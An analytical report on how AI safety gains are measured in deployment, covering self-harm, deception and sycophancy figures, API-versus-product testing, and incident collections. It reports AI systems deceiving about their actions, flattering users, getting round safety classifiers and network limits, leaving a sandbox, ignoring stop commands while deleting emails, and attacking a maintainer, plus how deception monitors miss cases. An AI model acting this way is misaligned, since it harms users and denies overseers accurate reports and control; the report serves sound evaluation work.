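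The pattern continued in 2026, though the reports gave less detail. On hard self-harm prompts, the failure rate rose from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 Instant to 10.5% with GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) that it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during online experiments and would investigate the disparity. In May, its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) included much the same statement about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, the share of responses that broke the emotional-reliance policy had risen from 0.5% to 3.7%, though OpenAI did not find the rise statistically significant.

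These live results are reassuring only if the experiments were large enough to detect an increase. If the rate of undesired self-harm responses had been 10 per 100,000, reliably detecting a 36% rise would have taken about 1.4 million conversations in each group. OpenAI gave neither the rates nor the sample sizes.

Some of OpenAI's later announcements contain no live results. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), for example, describes a system that writes short safety notes about earlier conversations so that the model can recognise risk that builds up over time. In internal tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

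Those percentages are increases in safe responses, so they can't be compared directly with the 65% reduction in failures from October. If 39% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 50% to 69.5%, which would cut failures by 39%, or from 70% to 97.3%, which would cut them by 91%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the reduction in failures would be different.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a test, released in September 2026, that covers everyday difficulties as well as emergencies. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it. This should make offline results more representative of what people ask, but the test does not measure how deployed systems respond. In the GPT-6 Astra system card that month, OpenAI reported results from its hard prompts and said it would continue to monitor online performance after launch.

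### Deception

OpenAI has published more live figures for deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it compared the reasoning version, GPT-5 Thinking, with its predecessor o3:

| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the model cannot overcome | 47% | 17% | 64% |
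| Questions that need a web browser, when the browser is broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Conversations representative of production traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

Real conversations rarely put a model in such situations, so the last row has much lower rates. The percentage reduction may be smaller there because three of OpenAI's tests closely resembled GPT-5's training, which included impossible coding tasks, broken tools and requests with missing images. The model improved much less on AbstentionBench, a public test of whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. The share it failed to decline fell from 56% to 47%, a reduction of 16%.

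OpenAI measured the production figure on a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking rather than the released product, using a monitor that read the model's chain of thought. On labelled examples, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. The 56% reduction is right if the monitor makes the same proportion of mistakes with both models. But if 19% of o3's flags were false alarms (0.9 of its 4.8 percentage points), and GPT-5 produced as many false alarms per response, the rates of correctly flagged deception would be 3.9% and 1.2%, a reduction of 69%. If the monitor instead missed a larger share of GPT-5's deception than of o3's, the true reduction would be smaller than 56%.

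With GPT-5.2 in December 2025, several tests and the live measurement moved in opposite directions. These are the deception rates in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had previously led to deception | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Missing image, strict instructions about the answer's format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
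| Missing image, lenient instructions | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browser | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

Monitoring of A/B tests before GPT-5.2's release found that deception in production traffic fell by 79%, even though it rose in tests with missing images and impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that some of the missing-image prompts told the model, for example, to output only a whole number, and GPT-5.2 did so instead of pointing out that there was no image. In some of the coding tasks, the request did not match the code provided, and the model tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considered this arguably benign because the model was making an honest attempt, so part of the measured increase in coding deception may not be deception.

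The 79% fall also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's deception rate of 1.6% as only slightly lower than GPT-5's. If GPT-5's rate was still about 2.1%, as in August, then the rate more than tripled with GPT-5.1 before falling to about a quarter below GPT-5's level. The monitors may have changed between measurements, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

In the same card's cybersecurity results, the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policy fell by 90% on synthetic prompts, from 7.0% to 0.7%, and by 75% on prompts from production traffic, from 13.4% to 3.4%. Here too, GPT-5.1 had been worse than GPT-5, whose rate on the production prompts was 10%.

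### Sycophancy in GPT-5

For sycophancy, a test result was unusually close to the live one. OpenAI scored GPT-4o and GPT-5's main non-reasoning model on a fixed set of messages that resembled production traffic and could lead to flattery. The score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model. The early A/B tests described above found reductions of 69% among free users and 75% among paid users.

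This is a fairer comparison than the mental-health one because both measurements used the latest GPT-4o as the baseline, and the A/B tests compared the models over the same period. The test prompts were also closer to ordinary use than OpenAI's hardest test prompts are. But the two figures measure slightly different things. The test score reflects how sycophantic the responses were, while the live figure is a change in how common sycophancy was. A model that flattered people just as often but more mildly could improve its test score without improving the live figure. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which might have been expected to improve the test result more than live behaviour, yet the live reduction was larger.

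More than a year after publishing these preliminary figures, OpenAI was still citing a fall of more than two thirds, according to *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends account of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

### Sycophancy in Claude's personal guidance

Anthropic has measured how common sycophancy is in live use, but has not yet shown that an update reduced it there. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started with a random sample of one million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from unique users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what to do in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. An automated grader then judged whether Claude had been willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion.

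Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, where Claude might agree that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic concentrated on them.

Anthropic found that people argued with Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people argued, compared with 9% where they didn't. But the extra arguments explain little of the difference in sycophancy between relationships and other topics. If the 18% and 9% rates applied to every topic, the extra arguments would raise the rate for relationships by only about half a percentage point. Something else about these conversations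 must matter more, perhaps the one-sided accounts that Anthropic also mentions.

Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial conversations for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. To test the result, it collected real conversations about personal guidance in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and gave part of each to a new model to continue. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder for the model to respond differently. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas of guidance.

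The two results measure different things, so they don't establish that sycophancy in relationship conversations fell from 25% to about 12%. The 25% covers whichever Claude models people were using in March and April, not Opus 4.6 alone. The test used conversations from users who had pressed the feedback button, and Anthropic chose ones that had gone wrong. It therefore measures how well a model recovers, which may have little to do with how often it needs to.

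Suppose Opus 4.6 starts flattering people in 25% of relationship conversations, and carries on in 80% of those. If Opus 4.7 starts as often but carries on in only 40%, the test will show that sycophancy has halved. Anthropic's live measurement counts any conversation that includes sycophantic behaviour, so the published live rate would stay at 25%, even though users would be somewhat better off because the flattery would end sooner. Conversely, a model that rarely starts flattering people could show a large fall in live use even if it is no better than before at stopping once it has started.

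Anthropic could settle this fairly easily by giving each model to randomly chosen users and running the same grader on their conversations. Sycophancy is common enough that detecting a fall from 25% to 12.5% would take only about 150 relationship conversations per model, and the original sample contained about 4,500. The comparison would still not show whether the new training data caused the fall, since Anthropic acknowledges that much else changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

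Anthropic does not appear to have published a later live figure for sycophancy, but it has published live figures for other behaviour. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on its automated audit, a set of simulated conversations that test for misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic monitored use inside the company, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain access to a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 5's responses. That rate was comparable to Mythos 5's, so the better audit result did not come with a clear improvement in this part of live use. However, the audit covers many other kinds of behaviour, and a difference between two such low rates would be hard to detect.

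### Anthropic's well-being tests

Anthropic had already used real conversations that had gone wrong to test how Claude responds to people at risk of suicide or self-harm. In an account of its safeguards for users' wellbeing, Anthropic compares Claude Opus 4.5, which it launched in November 2025, with the older Opus 4.1:

| | Opus 4.1 responds appropriately | Opus 4.5 responds appropriately | Fall in failures |
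|---|---|---|---|
| Single artificial messages showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% | 50% |
| Longer test conversations | 56% | 86% | 68% |
| Continuing real conversations | 36% | 91% | 86% |

All three tests favour the new model, but the estimated gain ranges from 50% to 86%. The largest estimate comes from a test that uses conversations with older Claude models, which had sometimes handled them badly. Anthropic says this test does not show how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a conversation. OpenAI's deployment simulation picks its conversations at random, so most have not gone wrong.

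The results for sycophancy are harder to reconcile. In simulated conversations lasting dozens of exchanges, the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. When the new models continued older real conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic had not filtered these conversations for bad responses, so some may have needed little correction. It also gave no figure for Opus 4.1, so the new models can't be compared with the old one on this test.

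Anthropic attributes some of the difference between the models to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree users might find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. A developer relying on the simulated conversations would have seen almost no downside to this change.

Anthropic ran its well-being tests without the system prompt that Claude's users normally get, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations. On Claude.ai, a classifier also checks for signs of suicidal thoughts and can display a banner with local helplines. A user might see that banner even when the model's response is inadequate.

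## Checks by outside researchers

Nearly all the figures on how ChatGPT and Claude behave in real use come from the companies that run them. Outside researchers can collect complaints from users, but they mostly run their own tests, without much of the information developers have. They cannot see private conversations, so they don't know how common each kind of request is and cannot weight a test to match real use. They cannot read the chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders rely on to identify many kinds of deception. They often don't know which model answered, because ChatGPT can switch models in the middle of a conversation. They have no record of the changes a company makes to its models, filters and system messages, so they may not be able to tell why a result changed.

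### Replaying public conversations

Deployment simulation, in which a new model continues past conversations, normally needs recent private data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether old public conversations could replace such data. Both researchers work at OpenAI, so they could check their results against real failure rates.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for permission to publish the transcripts without identifying details. Sheahan and Carroll picked about 100,000 conversations at random and had five OpenAI models write a new final response to each: o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They used a grader based on GPT-5 Thinking to look for 19 kinds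 of harmful or misaligned behaviour. They then compared the results with rates in production traffic, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

Predictions from WildChat conversations were within a factor of 11 of the real rate 95% of the time, even though the conversations were two to three years old and people who agree to publish their chats may keep sensitive matters out of them. For a behaviour that really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, that range runs from about 1 to 110. Williams and colleagues report WildChat results for only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was much smaller, a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent ChatGPT conversations.

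Errors of this size make it hard to check a reported gain. If an update cuts failures by 65%, the old rate was 2.9 times the new one, which is not much more than the average error. An outsider can check the gain more accurately by replaying the same conversations with the old and new models, so that shared errors cancel out.

Sheahan and Carroll tested how well WildChat distinguishes between models by ranking the five models on each behaviour, once by their real rates and once by their WildChat rates. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. With five models, a correlation of 0.6 could mean that the first and third had swapped places, leaving seven of the ten pairs in the right order. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.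 The public data therefore contain information about changes between releases, but an outsider relying on them would pick the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

Outsiders usually have to grade responses without the chain of thought. The researchers tested what this costs by hiding it from the grader, which could still see the final response and any use of tools. These are the average errors for misaligned behaviours, as factors:

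| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| With the chain of thought | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Without it | 3.1 | 4.0 |

The figures differ because the two reports cover different models. In both, losing the chain of thought raises the average error modestly, and in the three-model version the increase could be due to chance. For concealed uncertainty, however, the error roughly tripled. A grader can hardly tell that a model concealed uncertainty without knowing that it was uncertain. Outsiders would probably struggle most to check gains in honesty, such as the falls in deception that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

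Predictions from WildChat were also poor for six behaviours that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. The 37 can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table, because these six are most of the eight behaviours that the 3.6 covers. A few very large errors may account for the difference. The real rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks are much less common than in Codex, so predictions from WildChat might be even worse for a coding agent.

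One of the six, calculator hacking, did appear in the replay. GPT-5.1 showed it on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use, although those conversations took place long before any model showed this behavior. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, so this does not show that an outsider would have discovered it.

Sheahan and Carroll also had the advantages of running the models with the same safety stack as in production and using OpenAI's own definitions of each failure. Outsiders cannot repeat the validation for another company's models without that company's data. Williams and colleagues point out that WildChat consists of early ChatGPT conversations, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

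### Agreement with the Petri audit

Sheahan and Carroll next gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour, without being given a list of what to count. They then compared the ranking with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models through long invented conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

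Such close agreement is odd because the prompts have so little in common. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

The two methods may agree because a model that behaves well in ordinary chats also tends to behave well when the stakes are high. Outsiders could then use a cheap public test to learn a good deal about dangers they can rarely observe. But Petri's overall scores may depend mainly on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily to a request, because these are much more common than attempts to undermine oversight. In that case both methods measure everyday reliability, and their agreement is no evidence that WildChat can detect the serious failures Petri was built to find. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure which explanation is right.

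The scores also followed similar trends over time, which alone could produce much of the agreement. If each generation of models improves at both arithmetic and tact, ranking the models by either skill will give similar results. A more informative comparison would use models of about the same age and score Petri's most serious failures separately.

The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 reversed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs among the 15 models, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

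### Testing the API instead of the product

Most outside researchers test a model through its API, which lets their software send it prompts directly. This is much easier than working through ChatGPT's website, but it can leave out the system message, filters, memory and other features that the website's users get.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured the difference for GPT-5.3 Instant. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers seven areas of safety. They put each question to ChatGPT and to the API three times with web search and three times without, and collected all 4,812 responses within a week. The percentages of correct answers were:

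| | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, no search | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, with search | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, no search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, with search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search made both the API and ChatGPT less accurate. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's accuracy so much that ChatGPT scored higher. A researcher who tested the API without search would have found errors in 11.5% of SafetyBench answers, while ChatGPT with search got 15.6% wrong, an error rate over a third higher.

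The gaps between the API and ChatGPT are small, and without search only the one on SafetyBench was statistically significant. In that test, 85.9% of ChatGPT's answers were correct, compared with 88.5% of the API's. Encarnación and colleagues describe ChatGPT's answers as roughly half as likely to be correct, but their figure is a ratio of odds. Some of the disagreement arises because each system can answer the same question differently when asked twice. On SafetyBench without search, an API answer and a ChatGPT answer to the same question differed 10.3% of the time, only slightly more often than two ChatGPT answers did (8.2%). Two API answers differed 4.3% of the time.

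The API and ChatGPT differed more in their sources and response format than in the answers they chose. When both could search the web, only 4% of the pages they cited for the same question were cited by both. Without search, 39.1% of the API's SafetyBench responses contained only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of ChatGPT's. Researchers could not have graded those API responses for tone or flattery.

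ChatGPT was harder to test because the researchers had to automate a web browser, route their traffic through changing IP addresses and wait between requests. They also stayed logged out, so even these results leave out the effects of memory and personal settings.

API filters can greatly change a model's safety score. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) sent 2,680 harmful requests to each of 14 models and scored every response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance. Filters blocked every request to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 before it reached the model, and both averaged exactly 1.00. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the next highest average, 0.89, and the others ranged from 0.17 to 0.72.

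The two perfect scores are a fair measure of what someone using that API would have received. They don't show how the models behave without the filters, and GPT-5.5 failed nearly a fifth of OpenAI's hard harassment prompts with its safeguards off. The scores also don't show how ChatGPT or the Claude app would respond, since a company can filter its products differently from its API.

The next release could comply with harmful requests twice as often and still score 1.00, as long as the filters blocked everything.

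Naphade did not measure how often the filters block harmless requests. They may do so often, because some of the categories are not obviously dangerous. On advice in heavily regulated industries, Haiku 4.5 averaged only 0.42, and several other models scored close to zero, meaning they nearly always complied. A filter that blocks every such request could easily block reasonable questions too.

### Was GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o?

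OpenAI had found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. But in October 2025, two months after GPT-5's launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published safety tests in which GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. The group sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse (Quinn, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*). It judged 63 of GPT-5's responses harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's (Landymore, *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*).

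The group blamed "safe completion", OpenAI's newer approach of giving as much help as it considers safe. The group said this worked less well than outright refusal. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) describes the findings as applying to GPT-5 "when integrated into ChatGPT". OpenAI objected that the group had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and that the tests did not reflect changes it had made in early October.

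Chance could also explain the result. If the models were equally safe and their answers independent, a gap of at least 11 responses would appear about 15% of the time. If both models received the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison might resolve the question. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if the models differed on only 15 prompts and GPT-5 did worse on 13 of them, but a plausible one if they differed on 61 and GPT-5 did worse on 36.

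In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on OpenAI's objections, because they tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 both in ChatGPT and through the API. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns for each combination, with another model playing a user with delusions, signs of mania or an interest in conspiracy theories. Two research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

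In ChatGPT, GPT-5 showed about two thirds less harmful behaviour per turn than GPT-4o. That reduction is close to the fall in sycophancy that OpenAI measured in its A/B tests, although the two studies counted different things. Through the API, GPT-4o's rate of harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high as in ChatGPT, while GPT-5's was somewhat lower. A researcher with only the API results would therefore have reported a reduction of more than 80%. GPT-4o also suggested outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API.

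OpenAI was therefore right that API results can be a poor guide to ChatGPT. But in this study the API made GPT-5 look better relative to GPT-4o, so using the API does not readily explain why the Center for Countering Digital Hate found GPT-5 worse. The center's prompts were about different subjects, though, and the pattern might not hold for self-harm.

The objection about timing has more support. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October and compared the results with those the original test's creator had obtained from the same prompts in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful. By October it showed far more helpful behaviour than harmful, although its API name was the same. GPT-4o's results had barely changed. OpenAI's mental-health update of October 3 is an obvious possible cause, but the researchers had no record of what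 had changed. If the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the August version, its finding may have been correct at the time of testing but out of date by publication.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues is small, and the two assistants who did the grading often disagreed, with a correlation of 0.52 between their overall scores. The main results were the same whichever assistant's grades the researchers used, and also when GPT-5 did the grading. In October, GPT-5 was still sycophantic nearly once per turn in ChatGPT, so although it was a large improvement on GPT-4o, it did not handle these conversations well.

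### Scores that hardly move between versions

Outsiders can reduce the problem of changing products by asking several versions the same questions and grading all the answers in the same way. Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) did this in *HelpBench* for advice on digital privacy, safety and security. They rewrote 450 questions from Reddit, on subjects such as scams, stalking and hacked accounts, and asked each of 18 models every question five times. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each question, and a Gemini model used it to grade the answers. On a sample the experts also marked, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.85.

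The average score was 82%. Scores changed by only −3% to +2% between versions of the same family and size, except that Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 16% higher than Qwen 3. Much of that gain seems to have come from presentation. The share of delivery faults penalised by the marking schemes that appeared in responses fell from 86% to 34%, while the share of important facts included rose only from 83% to 88%.

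A score can also stay flat even when its parts change, if the changes offset each other. GPT-5.3 included 82% of the important facts, compared with 85% for GPT-5, but it met 92% of the requirements for a clear and relevant answer, compared with 82% for GPT-5. Someone who needs complete instructions for removing spyware might prefer GPT-5.

The scoring also makes bad answers look better than they are, because a response earns points for every listed mistake it avoids. One question is why a Tor bridge, a tool for hiding the use of a private network, works when governments could find the bridges too. An answer with no information would still earn 8 of the 21 points for factual content. The average therefore matters less than the number of poor answers. Across all the models, 14% of responses scored below 65%, or about one in seven, though Meiklejohn and colleagues report "one in ten". The figure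 was 7% for GPT-5 and 36% for Qwen 3. Some of the worst responses included instructions for removing an abuser's spyware but no warning that its sudden disappearance could provoke violence.

These results suggest that a new release may be no better in areas its developer was not trying to improve. They don't contradict the gains that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported, which mostly concern other kinds of behaviour. Seven of the eight researchers work at Google, which also makes the grader, but GPT-5 scored highest. The researchers tested the chat versions of models where these existed, but not the consumer products, so the scores may not reflect the quality of advice that users receive.

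### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A few outsiders see material that companies do not publish. METR, a research organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, has done several checks with this kind of access. In May METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI automating research and development, and explained its review process in an appendix. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated there that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Readers could therefore tell how much of the argument depended on evidence they could not see.

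In August, Anthropic published another risk report, covering the period up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR examined this rating in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20.

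METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which are the usual subjects of reported safety gains. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly wrote that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

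After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, METR thought that one of the company's safeguards, its monitoring, was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The public cannot check METR's judgement of those examples, but METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness.

METR's agreement applies only to the models that Anthropic had by July 2026. Claude Mythos 5.2, which left the sandbox at a much lower rate, came out in November. METR relied mainly on the limits of what the earlier models could do, so extending its conclusion to a more capable release would need stronger evidence that Anthropic's training and safeguards work.

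## What incident reports can and cannot show

Outsiders can also collect incident reports, which are accounts of an AI system doing something harmful or unwanted. Many come from ordinary use, so they avoid doubts about whether a test resembles real life. But they rarely show how often the same system behaved well.

### What one case can prove

If a developer claims that its model never deletes files without permission, one genuine case proves the claim wrong, however many tests the model has passed. A claim about a rate is different, because it allows for some cases. If the developer had claimed one such deletion in every million tasks, and people gave the model 20 million tasks a month, about 20 deletions a month would be consistent with the claim. Claude Mythos 5.2 went outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, so a report that it had done something similar in real use would not contradict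 Anthropic's figure.

Most reported gains are claims about rates. Checking one takes both the number of failures and the number of tasks, or denominator, for the old and new releases. The following numbers are invented:

| | Before the update | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 10 million |
| Failures per million tasks | 600 | 300 |
| Failures | 600 | 3,000 |
| Failures that users report (1 in 10) | 60 | 300 |

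If use grows tenfold and the failure rate halves, incidents rise fivefold. The developer could truthfully announce a 50% reduction in the failure rate while a newspaper truthfully reported five times as many incidents. Someone who saw only the incident count could not rule out that use had stayed the same and the failure rate had risen fivefold, or that neither had changed but users now reported half of all failures instead of a tenth.

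Reporting incidents as a rate instead of a count can reverse the trend. The OECD, which tracks news reports of AI incidents, has found that incidents get more media attention than before but make up a smaller share of all AI news. The falling share is not evidence that AI has become safer, because the amount of news about AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

### Nearly 700 reports from X

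In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, published *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of real-world "scheming". It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what users or developers want. Its "scheming-related incidents" also include cases that involved only covert behaviour or only a conflicting goal, such as an agent that openly ignored an instruction. Many of the incidents are therefore not scheming by the study's own definition.

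They looked for posts on X, formerly Twitter, from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chat, and contained either a word associated with scheming or an expression of alarm.
2. A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, leaving 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Excluding experiments, 895 posts scored at least 5.
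4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

To score 5, a post needed a clear screenshot or transcript, and scheming-related behaviour had to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour minor or the source somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more.

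The researchers checked the scoring on 52 posts. Claude agreed with the joint judgement of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they chose those posts to include examples of every behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts Claude scored in the study qualified. If Claude wrongly accepted one post in 1,000, about 180 of the 895 would be mistakes, and a check of 52 posts could easily miss an error that rare.

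Merging the posts made a large difference. In one case an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, removed hundreds of emails from a user's inbox and ignored repeated commands to stop. That case accounted for 112 posts, an eighth of the total, and the study counted it once. (The OECD's monitor went much further and logged the entire study as a single incident, under the title OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).)

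The study sometimes failed to merge posts about the same incident. It counts five posts about the coding tool Replit as five incidents, but two describe the deletion of a database, two describe the loss of a codebase, and one is a round-up of mistakes by several tools. The database deletion appears to be one that made the news in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors would barely affect the total.

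The study's strongest case, the only one to score 8, involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for anything like this. The case is good evidence that such behaviour also occurs outside contrived experiments. The most damaging cases, including deleted databases, are weaker evidence of scheming because, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept, the systems may have misunderstood their instructions or failed to foresee the consequences.

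### Why the count rose

The researchers counted 65 incidents in the study's first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold rise, far too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the posts from both periods, so a change of grader can't explain the rise either. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting, and say their method cannot reliably track changes in how prone models are to scheme.

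They had no figures for how much people used the systems, but revenue gives a rough idea of how fast use grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year, which is more than fivefold. At a steady rate of fivefold a year, revenue would grow by a factor of 1.7 in the four months between the two periods. If use grew at the same pace, a nearly threefold rise in incidents would remain unexplained. But the use of agents may have grown much faster than revenue.

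Several products with more autonomy also came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November, two versions of OpenAI's Codex models, and Claude Opus 4.6 with its teams of agents in February. Agents can delete a user's files, which a chatbot that only writes text cannot do. When people switch from chatbots to agents, incidents per user can therefore rise even if each new model is safer than the last at any given task. Users then face more risk, but the developer's reported safety gain on that task could still be correct.

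Attention to the subject grew more slowly than the number of incidents. Posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI rose 1.3-fold. The researchers estimated that incidents grew by 47% a month before any adjustment. Their estimate after adjusting for both kinds of post implies growth of about 27% a month. Over four months, incidents would rise nearly fivefold at the first rate and about 2.6-fold at the second.

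This adjustment accounts for how much people were talking about AI, but not for how well they documented their complaints. The scoring rules gave little credit to a claim without a screenshot, so if users learned to attach one, more posts would reach a score of 5 even if the systems failed no more often. Incidents per 1,000 screened posts rose from about 2 to 6, which could equally well reflect better evidence or more failures.

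Several modest changes could together produce the whole increase. Suppose, for illustration, that use grew by a factor of 1.7, the share of work done by agents doubled, and users became 1.45 times as likely to post a good report. If nearly all incidents involve agents, the number of reports would rise by a factor of 1.7 × 2 × 1.45, or about 4.9, even if agents failed at a given task as often as before. The failure rate could also have risen or fallen.

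Later counts make a steady upward trend less likely. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports that the Centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June figure. The June count was therefore only about half that of the last 32 days of the original study. If the observatory still counted in the same way, incidents halved within a few months and then doubled. Agent use is unlikely to have changed that much, so the failure rate or the reporting probably did.

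The reports also come from a narrow group. Software developers posted most of the 2026 cases, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), and a case enters the data only if someone notices it, recognises that it matters and posts it publicly. This limits what the reports can show about deception, because an update that made a model better at hiding its actions could reduce the number of reports.

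### Four incidents during Claude's cybersecurity tests

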